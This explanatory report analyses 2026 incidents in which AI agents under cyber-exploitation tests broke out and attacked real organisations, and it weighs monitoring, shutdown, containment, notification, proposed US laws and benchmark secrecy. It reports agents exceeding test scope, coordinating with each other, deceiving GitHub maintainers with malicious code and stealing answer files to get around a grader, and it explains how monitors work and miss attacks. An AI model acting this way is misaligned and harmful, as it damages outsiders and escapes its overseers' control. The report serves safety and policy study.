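Security monitoring normally looks for attacks, but in an exploitation test the agent is supposed to attack something, and it may try methods the designers didn't foresee. Irregular says unauthorized activity is hard to find in these tests because the permitted activity also looks suspicious.

This is worse because real incidents are rare. If one run in 10,000 leads to an incident, a monitor that catches every incident and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary runs will give staff about 100 false alarms for each real one. Irregular's incidents were rarer still and usually came late in long runs.

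A monitor works better if it checks who the agent is attacking as well as what the agent is doing. Anthropic's practices require testers to give the monitor the scope of the exercise. The monitor then follows the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and it alerts a person and ends the run if the agent goes out of scope. If Irregular had used such a monitor, the first request to a real company's website would have been suspicious, even though the same request to the simulated company was part of the task.

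Monitoring works best on a closed network, where any contact with the outside is a warning sign. AISI's test was much harder to monitor because the agents were allowed online, and the malicious code change on GitHub set off no alarm. Testers who open the network for realism therefore make monitoring less reliable when people outside the test depend on it most.

Live monitoring can also prevent harm. Anthropic has built a classifier that looks for aggressive probing of the test environment, attempts to escape and unexpected internet access. When it detects one of these, it blocks the action before the agent's tool carries it out, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm therefore ends a legitimate attempt, which can lower the model's score. Reviewing transcripts afterwards takes fewer resources, but in January's incident it would only have helped Anthropic identify the affected parties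 sooner.

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) on monitoring cautions that many of the techniques are new and that researchers know little about how well they work or where they fail.

### OpenAI's claim of an earlier alarm

OpenAI has expanded its use of monitors that read a model's reasoning along with its actions. It says that its present system, if running in July, would have alerted the security team "more than a day" before the models breached Hugging Face. OpenAI also tested a second system, which reviews risky actions in its coding product, on records from the attack. In preliminary experiments, that system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined.

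Both results come from retrospective tests. Before making the claim, OpenAI had studied the attack closely and used what it learned to improve its searches for this kind of behaviour. A monitor that detects a known attack may still miss a different one. OpenAI also doesn't report how often the monitor would have raised an alarm during ordinary ExploitGym runs. Without that number, nobody can tell whether the July alarm would have stood out or been one of hundreds.

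An alarm just over a day before the breach would still have come about two days after the agents reached the internet. They got online at the start of 8 July and first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face early on 11 July.

A more convincing test would use runs the monitor's designers had never seen, with a few out-of-scope attacks hidden among many permitted ones. The testers would report missed attacks and false alarms. The retrospective result is still useful, because a monitor that failed on the known case would be inadequate.

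### Who can stop a run

Detection alone would not have prevented OpenAI's failure. The company's monitoring raised an alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, but on-call staff let the run continue.

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding worrying activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and the people paged can end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

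The default has therefore reversed since June, and somebody now needs a reason to let a run continue rather than a reason to stop it. Whether this would have worked in June depends on what counts as a false alarm, because staff who think "this is only the cyber test" might still dismiss a real alarm. OpenAI was developing a list of triggers to settle such questions. The list would include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between separate runs, both of which the responders had seen in June.

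Guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA similarly defines a control incident as one where agents take significant actions nobody instructed them to take and compromise limits the operator has set, with or without an outside victim. By that definition, the takeover of the package service in June was already an incident. The agencies also advise operators to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume. When OpenAI restarted its cyber tests in July, it had repaired only the flaw it knew about.

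Staff also need the means to stop a run quickly. AISI stopped its run within an hour of the alert, but at OpenAI on 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed before the first shutdowns. OpenAI is developing tools to find and stop evaluations across the company, and to end them automatically if nobody answers an alert. The Australian guidance adds that testers should rehearse an emergency shutdown, since an untested procedure may not work.

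If there are 100 false alarms for every real incident, staff who pause at each alarm will interrupt many good runs, some of which last more than a day. Pausing a run is less disruptive than ending it if the agent can later continue from the same point and the target machines stay as they were.

### Adopted and promised

All four organisations have described their changes publicly. OpenAI lists most of its measures under the heading "Changes made", but says several of these are still in development.

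| Organisation | Reported as in place | Still under way or promised |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Package service removed; virtual machines and two network layers for high-risk work; wider monitoring of reasoning; the 30-minute pause rule | Narrower network access across all research clusters; company-wide shutdown tools; continuous automated attacks on its own defences; triggers for escalating alerts |
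| Anthropic, August | Live classifier; stronger isolation for high-risk internal cyber tests; new practices for outside testers | Repairs to misconfigured sandboxes; review of training environments that remain paused; practices for partners who use Mythos 5 |
| AISI, October | Tighter internet controls; live monitoring; reassessed test design | Later phases of its security work |
| Irregular, after the disclosures | Affected scenario disabled; network fault fixed; further safeguards that it doesn't specify | Written agreement on each test's set-up; repeated name checks; better log monitoring; a public white paper |

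AISI's list is the easiest to check because AISI committed in August to making three changes before it resumed its highest-risk cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it has made all three. AISI was then able to resume most of its evaluations at the start of October, with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The pause lasted about two months, a long time given that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete has been doubling in less than five months.

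Anthropic briefly paused its internal cyber evaluations and stopped outside testing of unreleased models until the new practices were ready. An earlier effort gives some idea of the staffing such work needs. In April, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features. The changes included blocking outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. The April work did not cover tests on another company's machines, where the July incidents happened.

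Irregular's white paper was supposed to set common rules for such tests, but it does not appear to have been published yet. OpenAI agreed to take part in the paper, and separately promised to review its own arrangements with outside testers and to bring together developers, evaluators and national institutes.

Governments have moved faster. The US agencies published their ten practices in October, and *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls them the most detailed federal guidance on securing the sandboxes used to test AI models. The agencies' technical advice is close to Anthropic's. They tell operators to state the scope, give agents only the access they need, and prepare to stop them quickly. They are slightly more permissive about the network, recommending a strict list of approved destinations where possible and a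 monitored gateway for any access a test requires. They also tell operators to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

The US practices are voluntary. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes work with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards, but AISI does not seek to impose requirements. For now, a developer that wants an outside tester to follow any of these rules has to put them in the contract.

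## When is the measurement worth the risk to outsiders?

Better containment makes a test less dangerous but can't make it completely safe, so somebody still has to decide whether the result is worth the remaining risk. That depends on what developers, governments and defenders would do with the result.

### What the results are used for

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only through Project Glasswing, a programme that supports cyber defenders. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, say one of the main reasons was the model's skill at building exploits. They were most worried that it could gain limited control from individual flaws and combine these gains into a complete attack.

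ExploitGym and ExploitBench came out after that decision, so their scores can't have influenced it. Anthropic had instead asked the model to search for zero-days and build exploits for them. Tests like this can show convincingly that a model has a skill, but they don't measure it precisely, and Anthropic found no public exploit benchmark hard enough to do so. Exploitation testing in the broad sense therefore changed a major release, and the two benchmarks later confirmed how far ahead the model was.

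Developers now use benchmark results in their safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how several firms do this. They map the ways an attacker might use a model, design evaluations for the abilities involved and add safeguards where the results show they are needed. For example, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical partly because of its exploits.

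Thresholds like OpenAI's also help show when a further test is worthwhile, because a result is useful only if it could change a decision. Internet access can help an agent and rarely hinders it, so an offline test gives a rough minimum of what it can do. If a model crosses the threshold offline, the developer already knows it needs stronger safeguards. If it falls far short, internet access is unlikely to make up the difference. A test on the open internet is therefore most useful for a model that falls just short offline.

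*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) warns that an evaluation that misses a dangerous capability can lead to a harmful release, while one that is too strict can needlessly hold back a useful model.

Defenders also benefit from early warning. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available in 6 to 12 months, which gave organisations a rough deadline for speeding up their software updates. The open-weight GLM 5.3 has since built Firefox exploits, which suggests the warning was reasonable.

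### How likely is a breach?

Anthropic found six affected runs in the 141,006 it reviewed in July, or about one in 23,500. If every run has this same chance of a breach, independently of the others, the chance of at least one breach in 10,000 more runs is 1 − (1 − 1/23,500)^10,000, or about 35%.

But the runs weren't independent. Four of the six attacked the same company because they shared a scenario, an open network and an unlucky choice of name. Counting those four as one event leaves three incidents, or one in 47,000 runs, and lowers the chance of a new incident in 10,000 runs to 19%. Shared causes make a breach less likely in any one batch of runs, but breaches then tend to occur together. With only three incidents, the true figure could be anywhere from about 4% to 46%, allowing for chance alone.

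The average also hides large differences between tests. Anthropic's July report doesn't include how many times Anthropic ran the scenario with the matching name. If it was 1,000, the four breaches would mean a rate of one in 250, and another 1,000 runs would have a 98% chance of producing at least one more. On a network that was actually closed, 10,000 runs would carry almost no risk. The 35% combines tests that were nearly harmless with a few that an unnoticed fault made dangerous, so it isn't a forecast for any particular test.

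Agents can also make breaches by other agents more likely. OpenAI's agents recruited one another through a message board, and in AISI's test, later agents used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

The count of six runs is also a minimum. Anthropic found a seventh in August, and other breaches may have left no obvious trace. Johnson adds Google to the companies whose models have hacked real organisations from a test environment. He also reports that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. Their estimate is a guess, but few organisations have published a search as thorough as Anthropic's.

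The risk appears much higher when testers deliberately give agents internet access. In AISI's July test, agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. At that rate, ten runs would have a 57% chance of including at least one run in which an agent did this. About 820 of 10,000 runs would target outsiders, whereas Anthropic's average rate would produce fewer than one breach over the same number of runs.

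The two rates measure different things. AISI included failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only runs that got into somebody's systems. AISI also used a long, difficult task, with faulty prompts in some runs, and nine of its ten cases involved Mythos 5. The five models with no recorded cases had only 44 runs in total. Even at a true rate of 6.6%, they would have a 5% chance of producing no cases in that many runs, so the lack of cases is weak evidence that they are safe on the open internet.

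One simple way to reduce the risk is to run fewer tasks. If a model's true success rate on ExploitGym is 42%, running all 898 tasks once would measure that rate to within about 3 percentage points, and running a random sample of 200 would measure it to within about 7. The sample cuts the number of risky runs by 78% and is accurate enough for a developer who only needs to know whether a model's success rate is closer to 10% or 40%.

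### Four choices

| Choice | What it measures | What it misses | Who is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed test | Skill at attacking a given target with the tools supplied | Use of web searches, outside services and people | The tester, and outsiders if the agent finds a way out |
| Filtered or recorded internet | The same, plus finding and using public information | Use of live services and people | The owners of permitted sites, and others if the filter fails |
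| Open internet under live watch | Most of what a remote attacker could do | Whatever the agent would have done after being stopped | Anyone online, until somebody stops the agent |
| No test | Nothing | Everything | Anyone a badly judged release could harm |

A closed test suits benchmarks like ExploitGym because the sandbox can hold everything the task requires. OpenAI ran ExploitGym on Astra offline and still saw a clear improvement over its earlier model.

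Recorded internet is a stored copy of web pages that the agent can search but can't change. Testers can use a copy made before a flaw became public, so the agent can't find the patch or any account of how someone exploited the flaw, as it could on the live internet. The agent can still read manuals and research papers as an attacker would, but it can't log in to anything or contact anyone. The server that supplies the pages needs the same protection as any other shared service.

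Live supervision works for a small number of runs. OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for 29 hours while it built a browser attack. Supervising every run in a full benchmark that closely would take far more experts than any evaluator has, so testers would have to rely mostly on automatic monitors. Supervisors may also react too late. The harmful package that Mythos 5 published was online for about an hour, and 15 systems installed it in that time, so even ending the run ten minutes after publication might not have protected all of them.

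A developer that skips these tests avoids putting outsiders at risk from them, but it doesn't learn how dangerous its model is. It might then release a dangerous model with weak safeguards, which would put far more people at risk than any of the July incidents did. Pausing tests briefly is easier to justify than skipping them. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found suspicious transcripts, and AISI paused its highest-risk tests for about two months. A developer can delay a release until testing resumes, but it may be reluctant to wait while competitors are releasing new models.

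For most release decisions, it is sensible to start with a closed test and follow it with a test on recorded internet if the model comes close to a threshold. Testing on the open internet is hard to justify unless those two tests leave an important decision unsettled and the tester can watch every run.

### Does realism require the open internet?

Irregular defends controlled internet access by arguing that real attackers use the internet. A simulated attack without it is less realistic and therefore a poorer guide to how criminals might misuse the model after release. Irregular calls such access "at times critical", a weaker claim than saying every test needs it. AISI went further and made open access standard in its cyber tests to match what a capable human attacker could do.

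The argument for accepting the risk to outsiders is most convincing for the parts of an attack that depend on other people or their services. An attacker might research a company's staff, open accounts under false names or persuade an employee to run a file. A model that does these things well could be dangerous even if it is only average at exploiting memory bugs, and a closed exploitation benchmark would not reveal that danger.

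AISI also presents its discovery as a benefit of the test. It had never seen an agent aim social engineering at real people, and it describes this as the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover "in a controlled evaluation". But the evaluation wasn't well controlled if a volunteer on GitHub had to stop the attack. AISI later saw Mythos 5 attack outsiders in a simulation too, so testers can study the behaviour without involving real people, though AISI designed that simulation after learning from the real incident what to look for.

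A test can also be realistic without the internet. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* uses real devices and services with their usual defences, and Astra found zero-days in them without access to the public internet. Much of what makes an exploitation test informative is the target, which testers can bring inside the closed network.

Open internet access can make a score less realistic, because an agent may download a published solution. A real attacker could also look one up, but none would exist for a flaw nobody had written about.

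The tested model also differs from the one that criminals would eventually use. Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in its July incidents. If so, the safety test put the companies that Claude attacked at greater risk than the same agents would have in the released product. The tests therefore need stronger outside protection than the product does. They are still useful because safeguards can fail, and developers need to know what the model can do without them.

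AISI now rightly requires its staff to justify internet access, which used to be the default. The rule's effect will depend on which justifications AISI accepts, since an argument like "attackers have the internet" would justify every test. A useful justification would name the decision that the result could change and explain why filtered or recorded access wouldn't be enough. It would also state how many runs the test needs and who could be affected if an agent ignored its instructions.

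Someone with enough authority also has to make the decision. According to Johnson, the US guidance from October calls for executives to be more personally involved in pausing and restarting work, after staff have told them about the risks. The Australian guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, is mainly for the senior leaders who authorise such tests. Senior approval might have helped at OpenAI, where on-call staff advised that a worrying run could continue. But executives aren't neutral, because their company gets the result while outsiders bear much of the risk.

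### People who never agreed to take part

Companies often pay specialists to attack their systems. The two sides agree in advance on what the specialists may touch, when they may do it, and who to call if something breaks. The organisations that the agents attacked in 2026 had no such agreement, and neither did the two GitHub maintainers whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive.

Adding up harms and benefits doesn't settle the question, because people who gain from a test owe something extra to those they put at risk without asking. Preventing one badly judged release could be worth more to the public than a small company loses when an agent copies its database, so comparing totals would justify almost any test, however careless the tester was with the company.

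Testers can't ask permission from people they don't expect to affect, but they can keep agents away from outsiders, promptly tell anyone affected and help repair the damage. Prompt notice matters because victims may have no other way to find out. When Anthropic contacted two of the affected organisations in July, neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic identified those incidents on a Friday and told the organisations the following Monday. Three days is a long time to leave stolen credentials in use, but the earliest of these attacks dated from April, so most of the delay came before anyone looked. The victim of the January incident waited about eight months. A notification deadline that runs from when the tester becomes aware of a breach would have made little difference in that case. Notification rules therefore need to come with a duty to keep records and search them.

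US guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA recommends that organisations coordinate with the affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. It also recommends a channel through which outsiders can report an incident to the tester. Such a channel would have helped Hugging Face in July, when it had evidence of an autonomous attack but didn't know which company was responsible, though it would still have had to try several developers.

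Some potential victims can prepare too. SANS, a security training organisation, asks companies whether their incident plans cover a supplier's internal test breaking into their systems. That is a sensible question for a company that buys AI services, but it doesn't help a small business that has never dealt with the developer or the evaluator. Such a business can't reasonably plan for being attacked because a fictional company in a test has the same name.

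### Audits before a test and investigations afterwards

Outside auditors could check a test environment before an agent uses it, and would probably have noticed Irregular's open network. The US guidance recommends independent auditors and evaluators, but developers don't have to use them.

People disagree about who should do this work. Critics cited by Johnson argue that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few small research groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't use established security firms. The criticism is only partly fair to OpenAI, which did bring in CrowdStrike. An audit of a cyber test needs the skills of both security firms, which are well placed to test a network boundary or reconstruct a break-in, and groups like METR and Redwood, which know more about why an agent might cross that boundary.

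Outside access also creates risks, because auditors may need to see secret models or use versions without safeguards. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats outside evaluators' access as something to be managed securely. This should be a small obstacle to auditing containment, because an auditor can check firewall rules, credentials and shutdown procedures without running the model.

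Audits don't explain why a breach happened, so METR also wants independent investigations of serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR proposes that companies log every case of serious misbehaviour by an agent and examine the worst in depth. Two months before the Hugging Face disclosure, METR published a report documenting 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

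In METR's proposal, investigators would first establish which models took part, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning changed and whether the agents deceived people or worked together. The investigators would then look for causes in training and judge whether the company's planned fixes would address them. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. In the most thorough version, they would also retrain without parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

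The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had far less access than this. They couldn't run the main model involved, and they had six days, while METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months. METR has an interest in the proposal because it would probably carry out some of these investigations. But the limits on the first investigation support the proposal, since some of the most important questions, including why OpenAI let the run continue in June, were outside the investigation's scope.

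A company could publish a short factual account within days and leave the causes to a longer investigation. This would give victims the information they need without pressing investigators to guess at motives. METR suggests something similar.

### What proposed US laws would cover

The best-known proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran. It would require large AI companies to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and to keep the ability to shut down their systems. After an incident, the department could order a company to restrict or shut down a system, and fine it up to $20 million a day for defying the order.

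Lieu and Moran introduced the bill on 23 July and cited the Hugging Face breach as an example of the danger. But according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026), the draft was dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. The timing may explain why the bill handles that kind of incident so poorly.

It covers only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and the bill defines it as taking place in a controlled environment, which an agent loose on the internet has arguably left. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could say that its agents were still taking a structured test while they attacked Hugging Face. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security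 Incident* also concludes that the breach might not qualify.

A second gap is that the bill applies only to companies that offer a system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. OpenAI never sold the research model that led the attack, so the bill would probably not cover that model, though it might cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part. Irregular and AISI don't sell models of their own, so they would have no duty to report for tests they run.

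Congress could close the first gap by exempting from reporting only behaviour whose effects stay inside the test environment. Developers could then provoke dangerous behaviour in a sandbox without reporting it each time, but would have to report any that affected an outsider.

Another of Moran's proposals, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), comes closer to this. Its draft of 23 June would give developers seven days to tell the Secretary of Commerce about certain behaviour, including attempts to gain unauthorised access to systems. It excludes behaviour only if an evaluation designed to provoke it is the sole cause, the model isn't in production use and the behaviour doesn't indicate what the model would do in production. ExploitGym's designers meant to provoke attacks on the assigned target, not on another company, so the Hugging Face breach would probably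 have to be reported.

The draft also covers near misses in which something other than the developer's own safeguards prevented the harm, such as a third party's actions. This closely fits the case of the GitHub maintainer who rejected Mythos 5's malicious code. However, the risk would have to be serious enough to threaten national security or public safety, and a risk to one open-source project might not be.

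Neither bill would require a developer to notify an outsider whose systems its agent had entered. Reports would go to the government, and both bills exempt them from freedom-of-information requests. Confidentiality may encourage companies to report more, but the government could learn of a breach that the victim still doesn't know about.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require large developers to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow it. The auditor and the developer couldn't have a financial interest in each other. Government-licensed organisations would also assess the largest developers. The framework would have to cover protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but the bill's list of required contents doesn't mention containing agents during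 tests. So an audit would cover test environments only if the developer had chosen to include them in its framework.

The same bill would stop states from adding substantive obligations on incident reporting and audits. If the federal definition of an incident left out test breaches, states could not require reports of them. An outline that Trahan published on 19 November would let states keep more protective laws, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that no bill text had followed. At the end of November, the Kill Switch bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends, after which its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

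In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced US models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). For now, official demand for these tests is growing faster than legal protection for people outside the tests who could be harmed.

### Should tasks and answers be public?

A benchmark can justify some risk only if its results are reliable, and results are easier to check when the benchmark is public. Cheng and colleagues want more public exploit benchmarks, arguing that misjudging a model has more serious consequences as models improve. Anthropic has released the data and software for SCONE-bench. Outsiders can find mistakes in a public benchmark, as OpenAI did when it examined SEC-bench Pro's grader. They have to trust Irregular about FrontierCyber, which is private, and Irregular's customers include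 the companies it tests.

But publication also makes a benchmark less useful over time. Irregular argues that many cyber tests depend on documented flaws and public write-ups, which models may have learned in training. This may partly explain why Astra scored lower on recent V8 flaws.

A public benchmark could also help someone train a model to attack software, because it supplies hundreds of vulnerable programs and an automatic way to reward success. The flaws already have patches, which limits the direct danger, but a skill learned on old flaws may carry over to new ones. People who train open-weight models could use the same material, and the benchmark's designers could not stop them.

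Keeping the answers secret creates a different problem if an agent can reach where they are stored. The agents that attacked Hugging Face downloaded a private file of CyberGym material from a user's account. A password doesn't protect answers well from a model being tested on breaking into systems, and secrecy gives the agent a reason to attack whoever stores them. Secret answers should therefore be kept offline, or at least well away from any network the agents can reach.

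Benchmark designers can publish some parts of a benchmark and keep others private. The software, the grading rules and a set of older tasks are useful to other researchers and give attackers little they don't already have. Designers can withhold working exploits and a set of recent flaws until newer ones replace them. OpenAI's recent V8 test shows that a small set of recent flaws is feasible, though someone has to keep preparing and checking new tasks.

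Whether to publish the grading rules is the hardest question, because an agent that knows how a grader works may find it easier to cheat. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were largely trying to get around a judge that OpenAI's version of the benchmark apparently didn't have. If the instructions had explained the actual rules, many agents might simply have submitted their flags. OpenAI would have had some false scores to throw out, but the agents would have had less reason to break into Hugging Face.
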